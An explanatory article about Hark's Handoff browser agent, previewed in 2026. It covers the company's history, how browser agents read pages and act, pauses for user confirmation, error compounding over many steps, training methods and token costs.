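# Hark Handoff, the browser agent previewed in August 2026

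## What Handoff is and who made it

On August 5, 2026, the Californian company Hark announced its first product, Handoff, an AI agent that operates a web browser to order meals, book flights and run similar errands for its user. It runs on a virtual computer, a machine simulated in a data centre, so the user's own laptop or phone stays free. Hark called the announcement a research preview. It published its methods and test results and invited people to register, but the agent didn't become available to the public until October. In the accompanying press release, Hark (2026) reported that Handoff scored 97.67% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, and claimed this was the highest score yet recorded, ahead of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

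Hark listed everyday tasks for Handoff. It could order dinner on DoorDash or Uber Eats from start to finish, compare prices and book flights on United, Delta and American, or look up job candidates on LinkedIn and write to them.

### Chatbots, APIs and browser agents

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task, by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling. The user describes the task in ordinary language. The agent reads the page, takes an action such as a click, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it has finished or needs the user. According to Lu, Xu and colleagues in *Webwright*, most web agents work in a single browser session, one action at a time. Their own system, from Microsoft Research, instead gives the model a terminal, where it writes code to control the browser. Handoff is the more common kind of agent. Hark says it clicks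 buttons and fills in forms.

A chatbot, by contrast, returns text. Someone who asks one for dinner may get a good suggestion and a link, but still has to place the order. A browser agent can place the order itself, which also means that its mistakes can cost money. People usually reach an agent by typing into a chat window too, including Hark's. Wong (2026), in *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI*, described a demonstration by Abidur Chowdhury, Hark's head of design, who likened today's chatbots to the command-line terminals that came before the Macintosh. Wong found that Hark's alternative was still mostly a prompt box, but when Chowdhury asked for a Filet-O-Fish, Handoff clicked through DoorDash's website until he only had to confirm the payment.

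Software was placing orders with other software through APIs long before browser agents existed. An API is a channel a service provides so that other software can use it without going through its web pages. To get an airline's fares, a travel site sends a request with the route and date in fixed fields, and the airline's system returns the fares in fixed fields too. The travel site's software doesn't have to load a page or find the right button on it. Where a suitable API exists, it is normally quicker and more dependable than using the website.

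A service has to build an API and open it to outsiders before they can use it. Few websites offer a public API, according to Hark research cited in VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*. Kura, a start-up with its own browser agent, has likewise argued that much of what the internet offers is available only through pages meant for people. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for presenting tools to language models, doesn't solve this problem. Sacra's *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation*, an interview about another company in the field, explains that MCP is a layer on top of an API, so the API has to exist first. Where there is no API, a browser agent can use the website's pages instead.

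The gap is plausible, even though all of these companies sell browser agents and have good reason to emphasize it. A dental practice needs a booking page for its patients, but it has little reason to pay for a separate interface that only programs can use. Wong and Chowdhury discussed dentists as one of their cases. A person might want a dentist nearby who accepts their insurance, has a decent rating, offers a particular treatment and has a free slot before work. Finding one could mean checking ten practices, each with a differently arranged website. An agent would need to handle sites it has never encountered, which Hark says Handoff can do.

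Handoff takes time to go through web pages. The Filet-O-Fish order took several minutes, and Wong pointed out that he could have placed it faster himself in the DoorDash app. Chowdhury replied that the user can do something else in the meantime, as he was doing by talking to Wong. That is a fair reply for the dentist search but a weaker one for a sandwich, because typing the request and checking the result may take about as long as placing the order yourself.

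Hark says it started with the web because most computer use happens there, 74.9% according to its internal research. The press release doesn't give the sample, period or method behind that figure, so it is best treated as Hark's own estimate. The figure also presumably includes activities people wouldn't want to delegate, such as watching a film in a browser tab, so the share of computer use made up of browser chores they would gladly hand over must be smaller.

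### Brett Adcock's companies and the founding of Hark

Hark's founder, Brett Adcock, had already started four companies, according to The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation*. He co-founded Vettery, an online recruiting marketplace that the staffing group Adecco bought for $100 million. In 2018 he co-founded Archer Aviation, which makes electric aircraft and went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company. He founded Figure, which builds humanoid robots, in 2022 and Cover, a school-security company, a year later. He runs both Figure and Hark.

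News of Hark first emerged in late 2025, when the news site The Information obtained a memo to Figure's employees and investors. The blog post *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab* relays the report that Adcock was investing $100 million of his own money and wanted "human-centric" AI that would think proactively and care about people, and that the lab's first computing cluster had gone live that week. Hark launched publicly on March 24, 2026. Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026) also put the company's backing at $100 million.

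Hark was small when it launched. In its launch announcement, it said it had more than 45 researchers, engineers and designers, including recruits from Apple, Meta, Google and Tesla. The best known was Chowdhury, who had presented the iPhone Air at Apple's keynote the previous September. Six days after the launch, *Brett Adcock launches Harc AI lab* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Adcock, put the staff at more than 50.

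Hark said it had signed a deal for thousands of Nvidia B200 GPUs, which companies use to train large models, and that the cluster would come online in April. TBPN Digest reported that Hark and Figure would split a data centre full of B200s, also from April. If these are the same machines, Hark's share is smaller than its announcement suggests. Figure was already using Hark's voice API in its robots.

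On May 21, 2026, Hark announced that it had raised over $700 million from outside investors in a Series A, typically a young company's first big round from professional investors. The post-money valuation was $6 billion, which includes the new cash, so the investors valued the company before the round at about $5.3 billion and received roughly 12% of it. Parkway Venture Capital led the round. Nvidia and the venture arms of three other chip makers, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, also invested. The remaining backers were Salesforce Ventures, Brookfield, ARK Invest, Greycroft, Prime Movers Lab, Align Ventures and Tamarack Global.

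This was a lot of money for a company that had not yet shipped anything. The Next Web noted that Hark had not disclosed what its device would look like, what it would cost or where it would be sold. It also said that Hark could probably worry less than its peers about getting chips, because Nvidia and AMD are shareholders. Access to chips would help Hark train its models.

### Models, software and devices in one plan

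Hark set out to build foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on), the software around them and the devices they run on, and to design them all together. Most AI companies concentrate on one layer, such as the model or the app. Hark argues that people now use AI through chat windows on devices from an earlier era, and that these systems have no lasting memory of who is using them. It says a model and a device designed for each other by one company could listen, see and remember, and could offer help before the user asks. Hark planned to release software first, in the summer of 2026, and hardware soon after.

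Adcock has said little about the hardware. Curry (2026) reported in *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices* that Adcock told Bloomberg Hark was working on several devices, some for the person and some for the home. Curry doubted the whole category, because a good smartphone already has excellent cameras and plenty of processing power, and it suits text, which is how the vast majority of people use chatbots. Meta sold seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, a strong result for the category, but the world bought 1.2 billion smartphones that year. Purpose-built AI gadgets have done worse, and The Next Web cited Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 as failures. It said in Adcock's favor that he had shipped hardware before, at Archer and at Figure.

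A browser agent is a slightly surprising first product, because the March and May announcements don't mention a browser. They focus on speech, vision, memory and software that anticipates needs. But an assistant that anticipates its owner's need for a flight is not much use unless it can book one, and Handoff can make the booking. As Adcock said, "you'd never hire an assistant who couldn't use a computer". A browser agent could also support devices such as a pin or a speaker, which have no room for an airline's checkout page. Another machine has to handle the page, and a virtual computer in a data centre could do that. Hark described the Handoff research as a critical step towards its consumer electronics.

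In August 2026 Hark had yet to carry out much of its plan. It had made Handoff by post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. VentureBeat reported that Hark had not identified that model and meant to start pre-training later in the year. Hark had promised to build every layer itself, but its first product apparently relied on a model built elsewhere. Hark had not shown its devices either. When it released Handoff to the public in October, as part of the Hark Pro software, Wong asked about hardware and learned that Hark was not ready to share anything.

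### The browser agents already on offer

Handoff already had several competitors when it was previewed. Two days earlier, Google's assistant Gemini Spark had gained the ability to browse in Chrome with the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered web agents for longer. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) included OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Browser Use in its comparison of web agents in the spring of 2025. By the summer of 2026, ChatGPT and Claude could also work inside a person's own copy of Chrome through separate extensions. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *A cleaner way to let AI use my browser*, tried both for filling in forms and testing a website. He found them useful but messy, because each provider needed a separate way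 into the browser where he did the rest of his work. Among the start-ups, Yutori had $15 million from investors and a first product by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and its agents could watch dozens of sites at once for changes. Browserbase, which supplies developers with infrastructure for such agents, had raised $67.5 million, according to Sacra, and Asteroid was selling browser automation to office teams without programmers. In February 2026, Jain (2026), in *Online Mind2Web*, presented the start-up Blink as unbeaten on the same benchmark that Hark claimed to lead six months later.

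## How Handoff carries out a task

Chowdhury had Handoff order a Filet-O-Fish while Wong watched over a video call. Wong doesn't list the agent's clicks, but on a site like DoorDash the steps would roughly be to find the restaurant, open its menu, pick the sandwich, add it to the cart, check the delivery address and go to the checkout. A programmer could script these steps in advance, but the script could break if DoorDash moved a button. A browser agent instead works out each click from the page it has just loaded.

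### The virtual computer

VentureBeat reported that Handoff starts a dedicated virtual computer with its own browser and file system, and that users can connect their existing accounts to it. Handoff orders food almost entirely through the browser. It can save files, such as a downloaded boarding pass, in the file system.

Computers for agents often have a terminal as well, where the agent can type commands and run code. *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, a post by Carey and Carroll for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, points out that coding agents already work this way. With files, tools and a command line, a coding agent can inspect its surroundings, make a change, test it and carry on. These wouldn't help much with ordering a sandwich, but they could help with comparing forty flights. The agent can save the fares to a file and sort them with a few lines of code,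 which is more dependable than having the model keep track of forty prices.

### The loop of observing and acting

Once the browser is open, the harness (the software around the model) captures the current page and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action, the harness executes it and captures the resulting page, and the cycle repeats. The cycle ends when the model decides the task is done, needs something from the user, or reaches a limit on steps or time.

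As a formula, the loop looks like this:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\; o_1, \dots, o_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the model receives about the page at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The model, $\pi$, assigns a probability to every possible next action given the goal, all the observations so far and all the past actions. The sign $\sim$ means the harness draws the action from those probabilities, so two runs of the same request can lead to different actions. For the sandwich, $o_1$ might be DoorDash's home page and $a_1$ a click on the search box. Then $o_2$ would be the same page with a cursor in the box, and $a_2$ would be typing "McDonald's".

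*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) uses almost the same formula but adds a tutorial for the task as an input. It treats computer use as a "partially observable" problem, meaning the agent receives observations of the system but never its full state. For example, a menu page may still list a sandwich that the kitchen has run out of.

An action has to be specific by the time it reaches the computer. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, gives an example of a model's output that contains some reasoning about what is on the screen, followed by a left click at the coordinates 0.054 and 0.337, which are fractions of the screenshot's width and height. The harness converts these fractions to pixels. On the 1,280 by 720 pixel screenshots that the system's browser agent gets, the click would land about 69 pixels from the left edge and 243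 from the top. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of such agents, the harness also has to adjust for models that work on a shrunken copy of the screen.

Hark claims that large language models predict the next token while its own model can predict the next action, such as a keyboard input at a specific place, according to Mehta in *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks*. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the model in *OpenForgeRL* also predicts actions, by writing out the tokens that spell them. Handoff may well do the same, since Hark made it by further training an existing model.

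The formula also gives the model every past observation, which most real agents don't do. A single screenshot can take up thousands of tokens, so the small Microsoft browser agent described in *Fara-7B* (2025) keeps only the most recent screenshots, along with all its earlier thoughts and actions. According to *Probe to Act* (2026), agents in most earlier work discard all the old screenshots and page code and keep only recent actions and the reasons for them. If the second page of an order shows that the restaurant closes at ten, and the model doesn't write this down at the time, it will no longer have that information at checkout.

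Each turn of the loop also takes time, because the page has to load and the model has to process it. Twenty turns of 15 seconds would take five minutes, about as long as Chowdhury's demonstration. Some harnesses save turns by accepting several actions at once. *cua-speedrun* allows these batches, which the harness executes in order. Batching suits a form where the agent already knows what goes in each field. It is riskier when the first click changes the page, because the model chose the second click based on the old page.

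### Two ways of reading a page

An agent can look at a screenshot of a web page or read the page's underlying structure. A screenshot shows what a person would see, including photos, colors and layout, and works on any site, however badly coded. But it only covers the part of the page on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button further down the page. An agent that relies on screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can click the button, while an agent that reads the structure may already have it listed.

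Screenshots can also miss things that a person would see. The browser draws some elements outside the page, such as the options in a drop-down list and certain pop-up dialogs. *ScaleCUA* (2025) found that common automation tools leave these out when they capture a page. Its workaround expands each list inside the page and replaces each dialog with a look-alike. If an agent has a whole virtual computer, its harness can simply capture the entire screen.

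The underlying structure starts with HTML, the code that a website sends to the browser. The browser turns it into the DOM, a tree of all the page's elements, which on a modern site is often too long to be practical for a model. Browsers also keep a shorter version, the accessibility tree, which gives each element's role and label so that screen readers can describe pages to blind users. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki page in all these forms. In the accessibility tree, a line of navigation shrinks to a few numbered entries, such as a link named "Home". An agent can then pick an entry by its number without estimating coordinates.

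This only works if the site's programmers labelled their buttons. Many don't label them fully, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), usually because proper labels take extra effort. A shopping-basket icon may appear in the tree as a link with no name. *Region4Web* (2026) fills such gaps by adding the link's destination or the image's file address from the page code. This helps if the address contains a word like "cart", but not much if it is a string of digits.

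The two methods fail in different cases, so many designs combine them. A common technique draws numbered boxes on the screenshot around every element that the page structure lists as clickable. *Probe to Act* argues that these boxes clutter dense pages and can't mark a target missing from the structure. How much page data is worth sending also depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models made better use of full HTML when it replaced the compact accessibility tree.

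According to Mehta, Hark says that Handoff looks at a website's structure and at visual data to decide whether to click a button or type something. "Structure" could mean the HTML, the accessibility tree or a summary that Hark's harness makes from them, and the choice affects cost and reliability. Strong browser agents usually combine structural and visual information in this way.

Neither method gives the agent complete information. *StateAct*, a system that works mostly through code, is based on the observation that a screenshot captures only part of a program's state, and that different states can produce identical pixels. Its main agent reads files and application data directly, and needed screenshots and clicks on only 28 of 108 tasks. Reading data directly is a much weaker option for errands on the web. DoorDash, for example, keeps its orders on its own servers, so an outside agent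 can inspect the page but not the database behind it.

### When the agent needs the user

Handoff stopped before paying for the sandwich. *Fara-1.5*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), sets out when an agent should stop like this. It classifies requests by whether the user has approved the irreversible step, specified the task fully, and supplied the necessary personal information. Someone who only writes "please book me a flight" has done none of these. The agent should ask for the missing details page by page, fill them in, and ask for approval before submitting. If the user has also said that the agent may submit the purchase, it should still ask for the details but can then finish without stopping again. The previous version of Microsoft's agent never went past a step such as a final payment, which was safer but left the user to finish every order.

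The harness needs a way to pass control to the person and back. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* guide describes one for browsers that run in its data centres. The program creates a link to a live view of the browser tab, sends it to a person with instructions, and waits for a signal that the person has finished. In the live view, the person can confirm an order or complete a step that the agent can't. Handoff's stop at the payment has the same effect for the user, though Hark may use a different mechanism.

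Stopping for confirmation also weakens Chowdhury's reply to Wong that the user can do something else while the agent works. The user has to interrupt whatever they're doing to confirm the order, and if they don't notice that Handoff is waiting, dinner is delayed.

In Hark's August demonstration video, Adcock told the agent to put together a bouquet with particular flowers and "some of the florist's choice". A florist's website is unlikely to have a button that matches this request exactly, so the agent has to decide whether to choose something sensible or ask the user. Mehta noted that the video showed only part of the process, so viewers couldn't really judge how effective the agent was. They couldn't tell how long the order took, whether the agent needed help, or whether the flowers in the cart matched the request. The DoorDash demonstration is better evidence because a reporter followed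 it live up to the payment, but it covered only one order, which a Hark employee chose.

### A cloud computer compared with the user's own browser

Handoff operates websites from a computer in a data centre, whatever device the user has. Even Hark's Mac app, released at the end of October, handles errands through a cloud computer, according to *Hark’s free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands* (Vargas, 2026). Other agents, such as Google's Gemini Spark in Chrome, work inside the browser that the person already uses.

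One advantage of a cloud computer is that the agent doesn't take over the user's mouse and keyboard, but this advantage is now smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a person's computer in the background (Gangwar, 2026, *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*). According to Anthropic, on recent versions of macOS Claude works in background windows, generally waits while the user is typing, and asks before it takes over the full screen.

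A cloud computer can keep working after the user closes the laptop, and it can easily run many browsers at once. For Chowdhury's dentist search, Wong wrote that Hark would be able to load several browsers, scan the practices' websites and narrow down the options. If each website took three minutes, ten browsers could check ten sites in little more than three minutes, compared with half an hour for one browser. Companies that started inside the user's browser want these benefits too. Cubbins (2026), in *Aside outlines v2 roadmap, shifting focus to background automation and computer control*, reported that the AI browser Aside was planning a cloud service for background tasks.

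The cloud computer starts without the user's own context. A person's everyday browser is already logged in to dozens of sites and may have the right tabs open. In *Browser agents need authority-aware execution*, Eli lists the obstacles a browser in a data centre faces without this context: company logins, two-factor codes, checks for bots, and saved settings that exist only in the user's account. Handoff also can't access a file on the user's laptop, such as a CV for a job application, until the user uploads it. Connecting accounts to Handoff's computer restores part of this context but requires trusting Hark with access to them.

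### Errors over many steps

An agent can be very good at each click and still fail at a long errand. Suppose a task takes $N$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{N}$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. Ordering a sandwich may take 20 steps, and booking a trip with flights, a hotel and a rental car could easily take 69.

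Recovery changes the sum. If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, each step leaves a lasting error with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl[1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^{N}$$

With $p$ still at 99%, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 69 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 50% |
| Half | 90% | 71% |
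| Nine in ten | 98% | 93% |

Repairing half the mistakes therefore helps as much as making half as many. By the same formula, if every task took 20 steps and the agent never recovered from a mistake, it would have to get about 99.88% of its steps right to reach Hark's reported score of 97.67%, which is one mistake in roughly 850 steps. An agent with that score is probably repairing some of its mistakes, unless the tasks are much shorter than 20 steps.

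The calculation is a simplification, since repairs can go wrong themselves and take extra steps, which count against any limit the harness sets. The browser agent in *OpenForgeRL* gets at most 30 steps and 15 minutes per task. A more serious problem is that mistakes aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's history and its later accuracy fell. It also cites a collection of 2,518 trajectories in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often failed to recover after making one. The second finding is weaker evidence that one mistake causes another, because hard tasks produce both more first mistakes and more later ones. But if one error does make the next more likely, early detection helps more than the table suggests.

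*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) goes further and argues that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they don't notice their first error and so can't recover, rather than because they make errors often. The study covered three fields where people already use such agents, but it didn't test multimodal agents, so the result may not fully apply to an agent that works from screenshots.

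Asking a model to check its own work doesn't reliably improve its reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes makes it worse, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. In one comparison of three models, the weakest was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7%. This may be because the few errors a strong model makes are the hard ones.

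A browser agent gets outside feedback because every action produces a new page. If a click misses the "add to cart" button, the next screenshot shows that the cart is still empty, and the agent can use another turn to click again. But the next page doesn't reveal every mistake. If the DoorDash account still has the user's old address saved as "Home", the checkout page looks correct and the agent has no reason to go back.

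Some mistakes also can't be undone by the time they show, since the browser's back button won't cancel a paid order. An agent could try to predict the result of a click before making it. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* tested agents that predict the next screen for several possible actions and choose among them, but this helped little when the agents already had a tutorial for the task. For a food order, a pause before payment is a simpler safeguard. The user knows where they live and what they wanted to eat, so if they read the page before confirming, they can catch a wrong address that the agent had no way to notice.

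## How the model was trained, and what it costs to run

Hark post-trained the model behind Handoff with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what worked. Hark said that a stage called mid-training was under way and that pre-training would follow later in 2026.

Hark hasn't named the starting model and, according to VentureBeat, hasn't specified its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of Handoff's skill came from Hark's work and how much the starting model already had. Accounts of how long the work took also differ. Hark says in its press release that it spent "the better part of a year" on its browsing technology, while the other account is six months. Both could be right if the shorter figure covers only Handoff, since Hark's first computing cluster had been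 running since late 2025.

### Training in reverse order

A company that builds a model from scratch starts with pre-training. The model's parameters begin as random numbers, and it learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, often with images. This gives it general knowledge, such as what a shopping cart is for. Mid-training continues with much the same kind of prediction on a narrower selection of material, which for a browser agent could be screenshots, page code and recorded browsing sessions. Post-training comes last and teaches the model to carry out requests.

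Hark is going through these stages in reverse order. According to Mehta, Hark says that starting with post-training lets it improve its data pipeline, training infrastructure and techniques more quickly. This makes sense because post-training can need relatively little computing. Awadallah and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Fara-1.5 model, which has 27 billion parameters, in about five days on 64 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Two thousand of Hark's own B200s could do the same computing in about four hours, although that leaves out the work of producing the training examples. A large pre-training run can occupy a cluster for weeks or months, so a mistake in the data wastes far more computing time at that stage.

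Hark can also reuse the practice tasks and the software that grades them for its next model, and in the meantime it has a product to release. But it depends on whoever built the starting model, and if that model is openly available, a competitor can start from it too.

### The next-action claim

Hark's contrast between predicting the next action and predicting the next token doesn't hold for models that write their actions as tokens. Awadallah and colleagues state that one such model, Fara-1.5, produces all its output, including click coordinates, from its ordinary vocabulary.

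If an action $a$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, and $h$ stands for the request and everything the model has received so far, the probability of the action is

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

Each factor is a next-token prediction, and the product of the factors is a prediction of the next action, so a language model can predict tokens and actions at once.

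Some models have a different design. *ShowUI-π* (2026) describes a flow-based model for dragging objects across a screen. Models of this type usually start from random noise and gradually reshape it into the output. Given only a single screenshot, this one produces the whole drag movement at once. Neel, a developer, announced a computer-use model on the forum Hacker News and said his team was not working on language models. Their model works with video at 30 frames a second. According to the commenter cs702, the team first trained a model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled with key presses and mouse movements. That model then in effect labelled 11 million hours of video, which the team used to train the final one.

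The difference could instead lie in the training objective, which is what the model is trained to get right. Fara-1.5 receives screenshots, but its fine-tuning scores only the thoughts and actions it writes in response, not predictions of what a web page contains. One could fairly say that this trains a model to predict actions, even though it keeps the architecture of the language model it started as.

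Hark started from an existing model and quotes a price per million output tokens. Both facts suggest that Handoff writes its actions as tokens, but neither proves it, because a company can add a new output layer to an old model and bill for its use however it likes. To settle the question, Hark would have to publish some of the model's raw output, explain whether actions come from the same final layer as words, and say what it scores in training. If the output layer and the scoring were both standard, "next action" would just describe what the agent is for.

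### How other browser agents learn

Microsoft has published much more than Hark has about training browser agents. Hark may have its own methods, but it too must have needed many tasks and a way to tell whether an attempt had succeeded.

For Fara-1.5, a program explored websites from a large public index and summarized what each one offered. A language model then took on roles such as a student or a busy professional and invented plausible tasks for those websites. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, started instead with ten existing collections of tasks. They had GPT-4o write a checklist of facts for each task, then split the longer checklists to create easier versions. One task was to find an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the venue. Its checklist had nine facts in three groups, which yielded five easier tasks.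 WebGym's full training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites.

Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark on which Hark reports its top score, was one of the ten collections. A benchmark's tasks can therefore end up in an agent's training data without anyone intending to cheat. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by testing their agent on 1,167 tasks from websites they had removed from the training set. Hark hasn't described its training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it took a similar precaution.

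An agent can't buy thousands of plane tickets to learn how checkout works, and a live website doesn't reset between attempts. Microsoft's researchers therefore built working copies for agents to practise on. For Fara-1.5, they recorded people using applications such as email and calendars, and a coding agent built the copies from the recordings, usually with three to five rounds of human corrections. Each copy has its own database, so the agent being trained can send a message or make a booking without affecting anyone.

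The database also makes grading more reliable. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026), a later project with twelve artificial environments, compares the database before and after each attempt. An agent that reports closing a support ticket gets credit only if the ticket's record changed. Researchers can't inspect the database of a live website, so the Fara-1.5 team had language models grade the recorded steps against a checklist. Other checks rejected attempts that wasted steps or continued past a point where the agent should have asked the user.

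A copy of a website has to behave like the original to be useful for training. Microsoft Research trained one version of a model on short, self-contained tasks in shallow copies of two websites, and another on deeper copies in which early choices affected later steps. It then tested both on the live sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, training on the shallow copy lowered the success rate from 80% to 75%, while training on the deep one raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the shallow copy made no difference and the deep one raised success from 48% to 65%. The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but training on a website that is too easy can evidently make an agent worse.

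#### Learning from a stronger model

In both Fara-1.5 and Echoverse, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried the tasks first. The researchers kept its successful attempts and trained a smaller model to imitate them. They also barred GPT-5.4 from taking some shortcuts. The Fara-1.5 team, for instance, didn't let it skip several pages by writing a complicated web address, because a small model would struggle to copy that.

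The 9-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5, trained to imitate a teacher model, completed 63.4% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for the previous 7-billion-parameter version. The 27-billion-parameter version completed 72.3%. The teacher completed 83.4%, which Awadallah and colleagues treat as an approximate upper bound for this kind of training. The new training examples may not explain all of the improvement, because the newer models also started from a better base model.

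Echoverse offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same 9-billion-parameter model before and after training. The model's average score in the artificial environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites the model had never practised on, its score only rose from 40.5% to 43.4%. Microsoft Research says the gain was small because most of the training environments imitate applications that require a login, while the benchmark mainly uses open websites. Increasing the training data from 6,400 to 20,000 trajectories in the same environments left the live-web results flat or slightly worse, whereas adding new kinds of environments generally helped.

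#### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher to demonstrate the task. Bai and colleagues used a simple method similar to REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the model in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $J$ is the model's average reward, $R$ is the reward for one complete attempt, and $h_t$ is what the model has received before choosing action $a_t$. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the model's parameters that most increases what follows it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failed attempts contribute nothing to the update. The update then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely, so the model is in effect learning by imitation again, this time from its own successes.

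The model can therefore learn to do things that no teacher showed it. But it can't learn from a task it never solves, so the easier versions of tasks in WebGym are useful. About 80% of WebGym's tasks have only one to three facts to check.

On the 1,167 tasks from unfamiliar websites, this training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 26.2% to 42.9%. An agent based on OpenAI's much larger GPT-5-Thinking got 29.8%. The improvement is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach skills that work on new websites. Microsoft Research also reports that reinforcement learning improved results on unfamiliar tasks in Echoverse and taught the agent to finish in fewer steps.

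The method requires a lot of browsing. Bai and colleagues' system used 24 Nvidia H100 chips and 128 processors to collect 1,800 attempts in half an hour. At an average of 13.2 steps per attempt, that is about 13 browser actions per second. Hark has the chips for this, but it hasn't published Handoff's scores before and after each training stage, so outsiders can't tell what reinforcement learning added.

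### What the tokens cost

Hark's reported prices for Handoff are $0.18 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 costs $5 and $30. Handoff is about 28 times cheaper for input and 13 times cheaper for output, which fits Hark's claim that it can serve users at less than a tenth of the token price.

Input matters most to the cost of running a browser agent, because the model receives a fresh view of the page at every step. A 20-step errand with 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per step would use 200,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens in total. These numbers are illustrative, but they are not far from the developer sdan's estimate of 3,200 to 9,400 tokens per step for a GPT-5 agent.

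| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | $0.036 | $0.014 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.036 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.00 | $0.18 | $1.18 |

On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 costs more than 23 times as much as Handoff. The table also includes Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which was on sale before Hark's preview at $1 and $6 per million tokens. Luna costs five times as much as Handoff. It may be worse at browsing, but someone looking for a cheap agent would want to compare the two.

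Discounts for repeated input also narrow the gap. When a request starts the same way as the previous one, the provider can reuse earlier work (caching). LayerLens' *GPT-5.6 Benchmark Review* lists a price of $0.50 per million cached tokens for Sol, the top model in that family, whose normal prices match GPT-5.5's. If 90% of the input in the example were cached, Sol would cost $0.37, about seven times Handoff's undiscounted cost. A harness that keeps removing old screenshots would benefit less, because the text after a removed screenshot no longer matches the previous request.

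Handoff's low price suggests that its model is much smaller than GPT-5.5, or at least much cheaper to run. But Hark has $700 million from investors, so it can afford to price Handoff below cost for a while.

### The cost of a finished errand

The cost of a completed task depends on how many tokens and steps a model needs, as well as the price per token. Models also divide text and images into tokens differently, so the same screenshot can use more tokens with one model than with another. *Fara-7B* compares Microsoft's agent with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a competitor with the same token price, and reports that Microsoft's agent finished its tasks in half as many steps. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic's Mythos model may cost five times as much per token as Opus but makes up for much of the difference by using fewer tokens.

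Failures add to the bill. If an agent uses $n_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $n_{\text{out}}$ output tokens per attempt, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, and succeeds with probability $s$, then

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{s}$$

An agent that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs an average of 10 cents per finished errand. This assumes that someone notices each failure and that the agent tries again with the same chance of success.

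Token prices are some guide to what a task will cost. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the three GPT-5.6 models on coding tasks. Luna's tokens cost 80% less than Sol's, and its cost per task was also about 80% lower. Terra's tokens cost 50% less than Sol's, and its cost per task was about 60% lower. Handoff would lose its price advantage over GPT-5.5 only if it used more than 23 times as many tokens per finished task, so it is very probably cheaper at list prices and without caching. The size of the saving is much less certain, and calculating it would require Hark to publish token counts for both models on the same tasks.

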